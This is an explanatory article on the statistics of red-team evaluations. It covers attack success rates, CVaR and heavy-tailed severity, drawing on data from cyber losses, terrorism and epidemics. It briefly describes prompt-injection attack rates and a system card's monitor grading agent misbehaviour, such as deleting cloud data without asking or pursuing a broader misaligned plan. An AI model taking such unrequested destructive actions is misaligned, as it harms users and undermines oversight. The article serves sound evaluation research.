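# Estimating worst-case harm from red-team evaluations when severity is heavy-tailed

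## What does a red-team evaluation measure, and what would a release threshold compare it with?

Red-teaming an AI model means having people or programs deliberately attack it to find out what harmful output it can produce. Developers first used red-teaming to find failures they could fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that developers increasingly use it to produce numbers. A developer or regulator might base release decisions on such a number, and allow a model's release only if an estimate of its worst-case harm stays below a limit fixed in advance.

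Whether a release threshold can work depends on how unevenly harm is spread across cases. If all bad outputs are about equally harmful, a test of a few hundred prompts gives a fair estimate of the total harm. If a few very rare outputs cause most of the harm, the same test will usually include none of them, but will occasionally include one and produce a very large estimate. Two statistical tools seem suited to this problem. The median-of-means estimator splits the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme observation can distort only one block. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and insurance, is the average severity in the worst few percent of cases.

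### From prompts to a number

In a typical human exercise, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour and analyse the evidence. That is enough for finding problems. A measurement takes more:

1. Testers choose the inputs. These can be a fixed list of harmful requests, often rewritten to disguise them, or a campaign, meaning a complete run of adaptive red-teaming in which each attempt depends on earlier results.
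2. The model responds. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can meet a refusal on one try and full compliance on the next. Testers decide how many responses to sample, and under which settings.
3. A judge decides whether each response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain strings, or another language model.
4. The judge gives the response a severity, a number saying how harmful it is.
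5. Testers combine the results into a summary.

Most safety benchmarks don't grade the severity of failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass–fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

Where severity scales exist, their numbers often rank findings without measuring the amount of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means that the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. These definitions don't imply that a 4 is one-third worse than a 3.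 Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Raters score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily attackers could find it. The total sets a band from 0 to 4. Anthropic states that it intends the bands to be exponential, each several times more serious than the last. If each band were five times as serious as the one below, one finding in band 4 would be as serious as 125 in band 1, but averaging the band numbers would count it as only four.

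Judges also make mistakes, and for rare harms the mistakes can swamp the signal. Suppose a judge catches a fraction TPR of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful responses is $p$, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to construct two systems with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. If a harm is rare, with $p$ = 0.1%, and a good judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

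### Four summaries of the same results

Suppose a test yields twenty outputs with these severities, in arbitrary units:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 20, 50

If the testers call anything of severity 5 or more a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The mean severity is 100/20 = 5. The worst case found has severity 50.

CVaR needs another quantity first. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $q$ is the severity that only a share $1-q$ of cases exceed, and CVaR at level $q$ is the average severity within that worst share. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, give the standard definitions, for a random severity $X$:

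$$\text{VaR}_q = \inf\{x : P(X \le x) \ge q\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_q = \text{VaR}_q + \frac{1}{1-q}\,E\big[(X-\text{VaR}_q)^+\big],$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values by zero. Take $q$ = 0.9 and treat the twenty severities as if they were the whole distribution, which is what statisticians call a plug-in estimate. Eighteen of the twenty values are at most 8, so VaR is 8. Two values lie above it, by 12 and by 42. Spread over all twenty cases, those excesses average 54/20 = 2.7. Dividing by 0.1 gives 27, and CVaR is 8 + 27 = 35. The shortcut gives the same answer: the worst tenth of the list is 20 and 50, and their average is 35. (Some formulas for estimating VaR take the second-largest value, 20, instead of 8. The CVaR is 35 either way.)

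The summaries come apart when the largest severity changes from 50 to 500 and everything else stays as it was.

| Summary | Largest severity 50 | Largest severity 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Mean severity | 5 | 27.5 |
| VaR at level 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 35 | 260 |
| Worst case found | 50 | 500 |

The attack success rate and VaR do not change. CVaR does, which is the argument for using it, but nearly all of its value now comes from a single observation. At $q$ = 0.95, the worst 5% of the list is one case, so CVaR equals the severity of the worst case found. A plug-in CVaR can never be larger than that, however bad the outputs that the test missed.

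An attack success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attack. If a prompt works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had set one method's best of 392 responses against a rival's single response, and had concluded from scores of 89% and 31% that the first method was more effective. They also took 160 prompts with no jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each from a small Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with a slightly different judge, had reported a 31% success rate with one try per prompt. OpenAI does state the number of tries. On a set of 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, it estimates that attackers succeed against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts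 8.5% of the time.

The worst case found also depends on effort, and it is only a lower bound on the worst case possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. So when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, it describes only what testers found with the time and tools they had.

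### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. Prashanth and colleagues call a distribution light-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, $\eta_1 e^{-\eta_2 t}$. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that chance falls more slowly than any such curve. The standard example is the power-law or Pareto tail, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-a}$. A smaller tail exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. Some authors use the shape $\xi = 1/a$ instead.

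Two severity distributions can have the same mean but very different risks of extreme harm. For example, an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, and a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 with $a$ = 1.5 both have mean 3. Severity exceeds 30 in about one in 22,000 cases under the exponential and one in 164 under the Pareto. It exceeds 60 in about one in 485 million cases under the exponential and one in 465 under the Pareto. The CVaRs at level 0.99 are about 17 and 65, respectively.

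With $a$ = 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, as it is whenever $a$ is at most 2, so the usual error bars don't apply. If $a$ is at most 1, the mean is infinite too, and so is CVaR at every level, so there is no finite value to estimate. Theorems about heavy-tailed CVaR therefore include a condition to exclude this case. Prashanth and colleagues assume that the average of $|X|^p$ is finite for some $p$ greater than 1, which is true of a Pareto tail only if $a$ is above 1.

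Whether the tail is heavy also depends on the scale. A judge's score with a ceiling of 1 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, though the losses behind the score can. With exponential bands like Anthropic's, the band numbers can have a light tail even when the seriousness has a heavy one. This happens if each band is ten times rarer than the one below and five times as serious, and the pattern continues without end. Seriousness then has a power-law tail with $a$ = log 10 / log 5, about 1.4. Whether language models' failures behave like this is an empirical question, and *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) offers evidence on it from 21 models.

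### The reference distribution

A model's CVaR depends on the reference distribution, which is the stated population of inputs over which averages and probabilities are taken. OpenAI's system card uses two very different populations. Its "challenging prompts" come from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. For another test, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each, and used a monitoring model to grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 and none at severity 4. These rates apply to a population that can be described, but it consists of use by OpenAI's engineers, and the company cautions against reading the rates as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

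A reference distribution can also be artificial. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed procedure, which gives every prompt an exact probability. They can then estimate an exceedance probability, the chance that severity passes a fixed level under that distribution. They describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also explain that an ordinary red-team search does not yield such a probability because the search moves towards prompts that work, and the testers lose track of how common those prompts were originally.

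The model's answers also vary randomly. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed prompt produces the harmful behaviour when the model is sampled once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluations neglect this probability, although models now answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, an output with a one-in-ten-million chance per query would appear about a hundred times daily.

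### What a release threshold would be

A release threshold is a number, fixed in advance, that an estimate of harm must stay below for a model to be released. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) states a rule of almost this form, which admits only models whose CVaR at level 0.95 does not exceed a chosen tolerance. Three language models, two of which were also under test, scored eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and a formula converted the scores into severities. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean severity than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.46 against 0.45, but a lower CVaR, 3.50 against 3.78. A CVaR tolerance of 3.6 would therefore admit Gemini and exclude Claude, although a rule based on means would prefer Claude. The gap between the two models may be noise, since Abhishek and colleagues could not separate some neighbouring models statistically. They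 also say that their severities are not calibrated to real-world harm, so a tolerance of 3.6 has no meaning outside their protocol.

The level and the severity scale matter as much as the choice of CVaR. Under the same rule, the worst 5% of OpenAI's 54,218 tasks is about 2,711 tasks. Only 34 tasks reached severity 3, so CVaR can be at most 2.01 with the severity labels as they stand. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 such flags on the same tasks, and its CVaR can be at most 2.03. A halving of the most serious behaviour that the monitor found would therefore barely show in CVaR. Detecting it would require a level much closer to 1, or a scale on which a 3 counts for far more than a 2. Developers' existing thresholds mostly avoid these choices because they concern a model's capabilities rather than a severity statistic.

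### Two senses of "stable"

Calling an estimate stable enough for a threshold may mean that repeated tests of one model agree, but such tests often disagree. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), runs of an automated red-teaming search with five different random seeds produced from 0 to 16 findings per configuration. A developer with a limit of ten findings could pass or fail depending only on the seed.

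The other meaning is that the estimate is close to the true value. The chance that the error exceeds a stated bound should be at most some small $\delta$, the failure probability. Agreement between tests does not guarantee this. Suppose one output in 10,000 has severity 100,000 and every other output has severity 1, so that the true mean is about 11. A random test of 500 outputs misses the rare case 95% of the time and gives a mean of exactly 1. Two independent tests will both give 1 about nine times in ten, and both will be too low by a factor of about 11. A test that catches the rare case once gives a mean of 201, so no test of 500 outputs can give a mean near 11.

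Rerunning the same prompts is even weaker evidence, because a threshold meant to protect the public concerns the wider population of similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of population accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were chosen, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the population.

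The mathematics of both tools needs six symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of severities observed |
| $k$ | number of blocks in the median-of-means estimator |
| $\delta$ | failure probability: the chance that an estimator's error exceeds its stated bound |
| $q$ | level of VaR or CVaR; the worst share of cases is $1-q$ |
| $a$ | tail exponent: the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-a}$ |
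| $\xi$ | shape of the tail, $1/a$ |

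## Is the severity of harm from language models heavy-tailed?

The answer depends on how severity is measured. A judge's score capped at 1 can't have a power-law tail, but deaths and financial losses could, because any upper limit on them is far above the values seen so far. Power laws fitted to cyber losses and epidemic deaths often have tail exponents below 1, which would make the mean infinite.

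Real losses have limits, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats war deaths as a bounded quantity that behaves like a power law below its bound. A bound makes the mean finite, but a distant bound changes little else. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) fitted large data breaches with $a$ = 0.47 and a largest possible breach of 152 million records. Under that fit, the average large breach was 3.1 million records and the standard deviation was 13 million, about four times the average. The estimated bound was also too low. Even a version of the fit in which the maximum grew over time put it at 224 million for 2015, while Yahoo's 2013 breach involved nearly 3 billion accounts, according to *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023). *Data breaches in the catastrophe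 framework & beyond* (2019) placed the maximum in the tens of billions.

### Fitting ξ above a threshold

Ordinary cases carry little information about extreme ones, so statisticians usually fit the tail separately. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps only the severities $S$ above a high threshold $u$. Under broad conditions, the excesses $S-u$ then approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

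$$P(S-u \le y \mid S>u) \approx 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail follows a power law with exponent $a = 1/\xi$. If $\xi = 0$, the tail is exponential, and if $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$.

The analyst picks a threshold, often the 95th percentile, and finds the $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed excesses most probable. The analyst then tests whether the fitted curve matches the data and repeats the fit at other thresholds, because ordinary cases distort the fit if the threshold is too low and few observations remain if it is too high. With $n_{\text{exc}}$ observations above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_{\text{exc}}}$. A test of 2,000 outputs has 100 above the 95th percentile. If the estimate of $\xi$ is 0.7, the standard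 error is 0.17 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 1.03. That interval includes values of $\xi$ that give a finite variance and values that give an infinite mean.

Many studies of losses use the Hill estimator instead. It takes the $k$ largest values, divides each by the ($k$ + 1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The four largest of the twenty severities in the earlier example were 50, 20, 8 and 5. With $k$ = 3, the average of log(50/5), log(20/5) and log(8/5) is 1.39, so $a$ is about 0.72, but three observations are far too few to support that number. Because every ratio is at least 1, the Hill estimator also cannot give a negative $\xi$, even when the data have a ceiling.

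### Toxicity scores from four models

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied the threshold method to language models to test whether two models with practically the same mean severity and CVaR could still differ in $\xi$. Zhou gave each of four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) 30,000 text openings from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote one continuation per opening, and the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

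Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean severities are practically equal. A 95% interval for the difference must lie within ±0.10.
2. Their CVaRs at level 0.9 are practically equal, with the interval within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 observations above the threshold.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution fits both sets of excesses, according to a standard goodness-of-fit test (Anderson–Darling).
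5. Each estimate of $\xi$ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

A pair that passed counted as different in tail shape only if the 95% intervals for $\xi$ did not overlap and the gap was above 0.10. No pair met all the conditions, but three intermediate results looked like discoveries.

Zhou ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts per setting to test whether random noise in the model's internal representation of its input would change the tail. For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated $\xi$ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a gap of 0.28. Every fit passed the goodness-of-fit test, but each used only 100 observations above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of only 0.009.

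The second was an apparent heavy tail in all four models. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, $\xi$ ranged from 0.91 for Qwen to 1.21 for Mistral-Nemo. A $\xi$ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. At the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's estimate dropped to −1.01, because many of its worst continuations scored just below 1. Zhou then converted each score $s$ to its logit, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1 and has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile of the logits, all four fits passed the test, and the estimates of $\xi$ were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179. None of the 95% intervals extended above 0.11.

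Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the ceiling. The ceiling directly explains the −1.01, but the high positive values probably have a second cause. The average score in the Qwen pilot was only about 0.003, so the worst 5% of scores could spread over a wide range below 1, where they can look like a power law.

The third false positive appeared after the logit correction. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, and their estimates of $\xi$ differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals. No pair qualified at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which is larger than the difference between the two models, and the pair failed the fifth check.

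#### How many prompts a comparison needs

The standard error gives a minimum sample size for telling two models' tail shapes apart. If both have roughly the same shape $\bar\xi$ and the same number of observations above the threshold, the difference between their estimates has standard error $(1+\bar\xi)\sqrt{2/n_{\text{exc}}}$. Zhou's formula for detecting a true gap of $\Delta\xi$ is

$$n_{\text{exc}} \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(1+\bar\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}.$$

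For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $\bar\xi$ = 0, the requirement becomes about $15.7/(\Delta\xi)^2$:

| Gap in ξ to detect | Observations above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model, using the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

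More data is needed when the tails are heavier. With $\bar\xi$ = 0.7, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 4,500 observations above the threshold, or about 91,000 prompts per model. Zhou's rule for declaring a difference is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 observations above the threshold, the rule detected a true gap of 0.10 less than half the time and reached 80% detection only at a gap of about 0.15.

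The formula also shows that Zhou's final comparison had too little data to detect a modest difference in $\xi$. Only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was close enough in mean and CVaR to qualify at the 99th percentile. Its gap in $\xi$ was 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. The 30,000 prompts give at most 300 observations above the 99th percentile, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires. With 300, the formula gives a reliably detectable gap of about 0.23, so the two models' values of $\xi$ could easily differ by 0.1 or 0.2 without the study detecting it. Zhou had originally planned to use the 95th percentile and chose the 99th after seeing which fits passed.

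Zhou's second severity score measured how improbable each continuation was according to a Qwen model. This score has no ceiling, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the models' tails. Many of the highest-scoring continuations were stray code, website boilerplate and odd instructions, and a single curve describes such a mixture poorly.

All of this evidence comes from one dataset and four fairly small models. The main score measures toxicity, and even a very toxic paragraph does a different kind of harm from working instructions for a weapon. Zhou also had no real case in which $\xi$ differed between models, so the results on real outputs show only that the checks can reject false positives.

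### Cyber losses, attacks and epidemics

Work on AI losses has so far assumed a heavy tail or warned of one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers do little to control extreme risks. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with known losses from an older technology and adds a small probability of a generalized Pareto loss. Experts may choose that probability and the shape parameter $\xi$, then revise them as AI incidents accumulate.

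Longer records exist for harms that misused AI could make larger or more frequent. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, fitted a power law to the number of personal records lost per breach. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects later estimates for cyber losses. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used monetary losses from the commercial database Advisen. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims to count the victims of more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. Sources on mass deaths include Clauset and Woodard (2012), *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, and Corral (2020), *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*.

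| Loss | Data | Fitted tail exponent $a$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records lost per breach | 2000–2008 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Cyber losses | studies from 2019 and 2020 | 0.6 to 0.7 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
| Money lost per cyber incident | 2008–2020 | mostly below 0.5 | Malavasi and colleagues |
| Victims per multi-victim cyber incident | 2020–2024 | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
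| Deaths per terrorist attack, 10 or more | 1968–2007 | 1.4 ± 0.1 | Clauset and Woodard |
| Deaths per epidemic, above 33,000 | 429 BC–2020 | 0.34 | Corral |

(Some of these studies report the exponent of the probability density, which is $a$ + 1. The table converts them.)

Only the terrorism estimate implies a finite mean. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe an infinite mean as a sign that the risk is so volatile that the mathematical model has reached its limits. An infinite mean doesn't imply that any single loss could be infinite. In their example, from French cyber insurance sold through brokers, claims came to 167% of premiums, but would have come to 85% without 4 of the 182 claims.

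#### Disputes over the cyber estimates

The lowest cyber exponents are also the least convincing. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several estimation methods to the same Advisen data and got widely different results. For the finance and insurance sector, the estimates of $a$ reported with a minimum loss ranged from 0.11 to 0.28. The lowest comes from treating every loss of $10 or more as part of the tail. It would imply that one loss in ten exceeds $27 billion, but the largest of the sector's 1,027 recorded losses was $460 million. A power law fitted to the whole range therefore describes the largest losses very badly.

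A rough check using only large losses gives a higher exponent. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 1.4% of losses in Advisen data exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Losses above the higher threshold are about 8.2 times rarer, so $a$ is about 0.9. This estimate is uncertain too, because only a handful of incidents exceed $1 billion, and the true exponent could easily be on either side of 1.

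Those few incidents also have the worst data. Peters and colleagues point out that billion-dollar figures are often rounded, and that courts may award sums that defendants never pay in full. When they left out some of the largest losses, the estimates again depended heavily on how many they removed. Depending on the method, the same risk could look affordable to insure or uninsurable. The data are also incomplete, since fewer than 3% of Advisen's 132,126 incidents had both a recorded loss and the company details that the two studies needed.

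Results from other data sources differ on whether the mean is finite. Eling and colleagues studied three databases and found infinite means in most cases, and a tail for malicious incidents that grew heavier over time. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which used complaints to the French Gendarmerie, found a finite mean. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance are always finite. Their estimate of 0.74 is for the number of victims, which only roughly tracks money lost.

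#### Disputes over deaths

Clauset and Woodard could not determine which distribution the tail follows, even with data on 13,274 deadly attacks. A power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential (whose tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law) all fitted about equally well. The estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 was 11% under the log-normal, 19% under the stretched exponential and 30% to 35% under the power law. The 90% interval for the 35% estimate was 18% to 67%.

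The exponent also varies with the kind of attack. Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of only 0.93 for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. They also report a heavier tail for attacks with unconventional weapons than for those with guns, knives and explosives, although unconventional attacks have been rare. An exponent for terrorism as a whole may therefore poorly describe the kinds of attack that people most worry AI could help with.

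Cirillo and Taleb had concluded from data on 72 epidemics that deaths follow a power law with an infinite mean. Corral showed that a log-normal fits the same data equally well. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics (more than about 350,000 deaths each). The fitted $a$ also kept rising as the threshold rose, as it would with log-normal data. Restricting the period or adjusting for world population makes little difference, since *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) gives exponents of 0.33 and 0.35 for those versions.

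The mean is still hard to estimate with a log-normal. Under Corral's fit, half of the expected deaths come from about one epidemic in 5,000, and each of those kills at least 13 billion people, more than are alive. The mean is finite, but much of it comes from impossible events. So neither curve is believable far beyond the data, and the mean depends mostly on what someone assumes about that range.

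### From scores to losses

A developer who wants to compare a model's harm with a limit in deaths or dollars has to convert the judge's scores into losses. That conversion can create a heavy tail by itself, as the earlier example of exponential severity bands showed. Suppose a judge assigns levels from 0 to 4, each level is 5.5 times rarer than the one below, and an output at level 0 causes a loss of 1. The factor of 5.5 is the one that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber incidents ten times larger. If each level multiplies the loss by $b$, and the pattern continues without end, the tail exponent is

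$$a = \frac{\log 5.5}{\log b}.$$

With exactly the same scores and frequencies, the choice of $b$ gives very different results:

| Each level multiplies the loss by | $a$ if the pattern continues | Mean loss, levels 0–4 | Share of that mean from level 4 | Mean loss, levels 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.46 | 1.28 | 1% | 1.28 |
| 5.5 | 1.00 | 4.1 | 20% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 18.9 | 47% | 64.7 |

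Adding two levels to the top of the severity scale barely changes the mean loss if losses double at each level, but more than triples it if they grow tenfold, even though fewer than one output in 5,000 reaches those levels. A test of a few hundred outputs would probably include none that severe, so the developer would set the mean by choosing where the scale ends and how steeply losses rise.

Zhou's light-tailed scores can also correspond to heavy-tailed losses. Suppose the logit $\ell$ has an exponential tail with mean excess $\sigma$, and the real loss grows like $e^{c\ell}$. The chance that $\ell$ exceeds $t$ then falls like $e^{-t/\sigma}$. Since the loss exceeds $x$ when $\ell$ exceeds $(\log x)/c$, the chance of a loss above $x$ falls like $x^{-1/(c\sigma)}$. The loss therefore has a power-law tail with $\xi = c\sigma$, and its mean is infinite if $c\sigma$ is 1 or more. The near-zero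 value that Zhou calls the true tail shape describes only the logits. Estimating $c$ requires evidence linking outputs to real losses, because toxicity scores contain no information about it.

Insurers have a similar problem when they cap payouts. The cap limits the insurer's loss on a claim, but Lopez and colleagues note that choosing a sensible cap requires knowing the customer's full loss. With a judge's score, the full loss may be impossible to recover. Zhou quotes three continuations from Mistral-Nemo that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional threat of murder, a rant about a football club and an account of an argument between passengers. Any formula that converts the score alone into a loss will assign all three nearly the same loss, unless it rises so steeply near 1 that tiny errors in the score produce enormous differences in estimated harm.

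## How well can a finite sample reveal the average of a heavy tail?

A test of 1,000 outputs can give a badly wrong estimate of CVaR even if testers can score every output's severity in real units, they draw each test independently from the reference distribution, and severities follow an exact power law. This is because a handful of observations determine the estimate, and those observations vary the most.

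### A Pareto example

Let severity have a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, so that the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-a}$. The severity that only a share $p$ of outputs exceed is then $p^{-1/a}$. VaR is this severity at $p = 1-q$, and CVaR is its average over all smaller $p$:

$$\text{VaR}_q = (1-q)^{-1/a}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\int_0^{1-q} p^{-1/a}\,dp = \frac{a}{a-1}\,\text{VaR}_q.$$

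*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) collects formulas of this kind for many distributions. With $a$ = 1.5 and $q$ = 0.99, VaR is about 21.5 and CVaR is about 64.6. In a test of 1,000 outputs, about ten fall in the tail, and the plug-in CVaR is the average of the ten largest severities.

Much of the true CVaR comes from outputs that such a test may well miss. To find how much comes from severities rarer than one in $n$, stop the integral at $p = 1/n$ and divide by the whole:

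$$\text{share} = \left(\frac{1/n}{1-q}\right)^{1-1/a}.$$

With $a$ = 1.5 and $n$ = 1,000, severities above 100 contribute $1{,}000^{-1/3}$, or 10%, of the true mean. A test contains one of these on average, but 37% of tests contain none.

| Tail exponent $a$ | VaR at level 0.99 | CVaR at level 0.99 | Share of CVaR from severities rarer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 46% |
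| 1.1 | 65.8 | 724 | 81% |

At $q$ = 0.999, the share would be 100% for every $a$.

In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) uses the largest observation as the cut-off instead of a fixed rarity. For a Pareto distribution, he finds that the part of the mean beyond the sample maximum is on average a share $\Gamma(2-1/a)\,n^{1/a-1}$ of the total. The gamma factor lies between 0.88 and 1 here, so it makes only a small correction. Applied to CVaR in the example with $a$ = 1.5, it lowers the share from 46% to 41%. For a normal distribution with $n$ = 1,000, the unseen part is only 0.0032 standard deviations, about a tenth of the ordinary sampling error of the mean.

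### Why most tests come out too low

Over many repeated tests, the plug-in mean is correct on average and the plug-in CVaR is nearly correct. In the example with $a$ = 1.5, the average CVaR estimate would be 63.9, and the true value is 64.6. But many of the individual estimates are too low, and a few are far too high. In the 37% of tests with no severity above 100, the estimate averages about 36. One test in a hundred contains a severity above 2,147. Because the estimate is an average of ten values, that one output adds at least 215 to it, more than three times the true CVaR.

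Taleb simulated the same effect for the mean. With $a$ = 1.25 and 1,000 observations, the sample mean fell below the true mean about 80% of the time.

Heavy tails occasionally produce estimates that are far off, even when the variance is finite. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, simulated a million samples of 3,250 observations each from a Pareto distribution with $a$ = 2.2 and calculated the plug-in CVaR at level 0.9. The true value is about 5.2 if the minimum is 1. About 98.6% of the estimates were within 1 of the truth, but the largest was 98.98. Each sample had 325 observations in its tail, far more than the ten in the example above.

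The skew can let a model pass a release threshold it should fail. If the model's true CVaR is slightly above the limit, most tests will give an estimate below it.

### Why CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR

VaR depends on how many outputs exceed a given severity, and CVaR also depends on how far they exceed it. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives the standard error of a plug-in VaR as

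$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{f(\text{VaR}_q)\,\sqrt{n}},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of severity. For the Pareto distribution, this is a fraction $\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{q}{(1-q)\,n}}$ of VaR itself. With 1,000 outputs and $q$ = 0.99, the standard error is 10% of VaR at $a$ = 3, 21% at $a$ = 1.5 and 29% at $a$ = 1.1. The formula also explains why extreme levels need so much data, a problem that Hult and Svensson (2009) address in *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling*. Moving from level 0.99 to 0.999 takes about ten times as many outputs for the same relative error.

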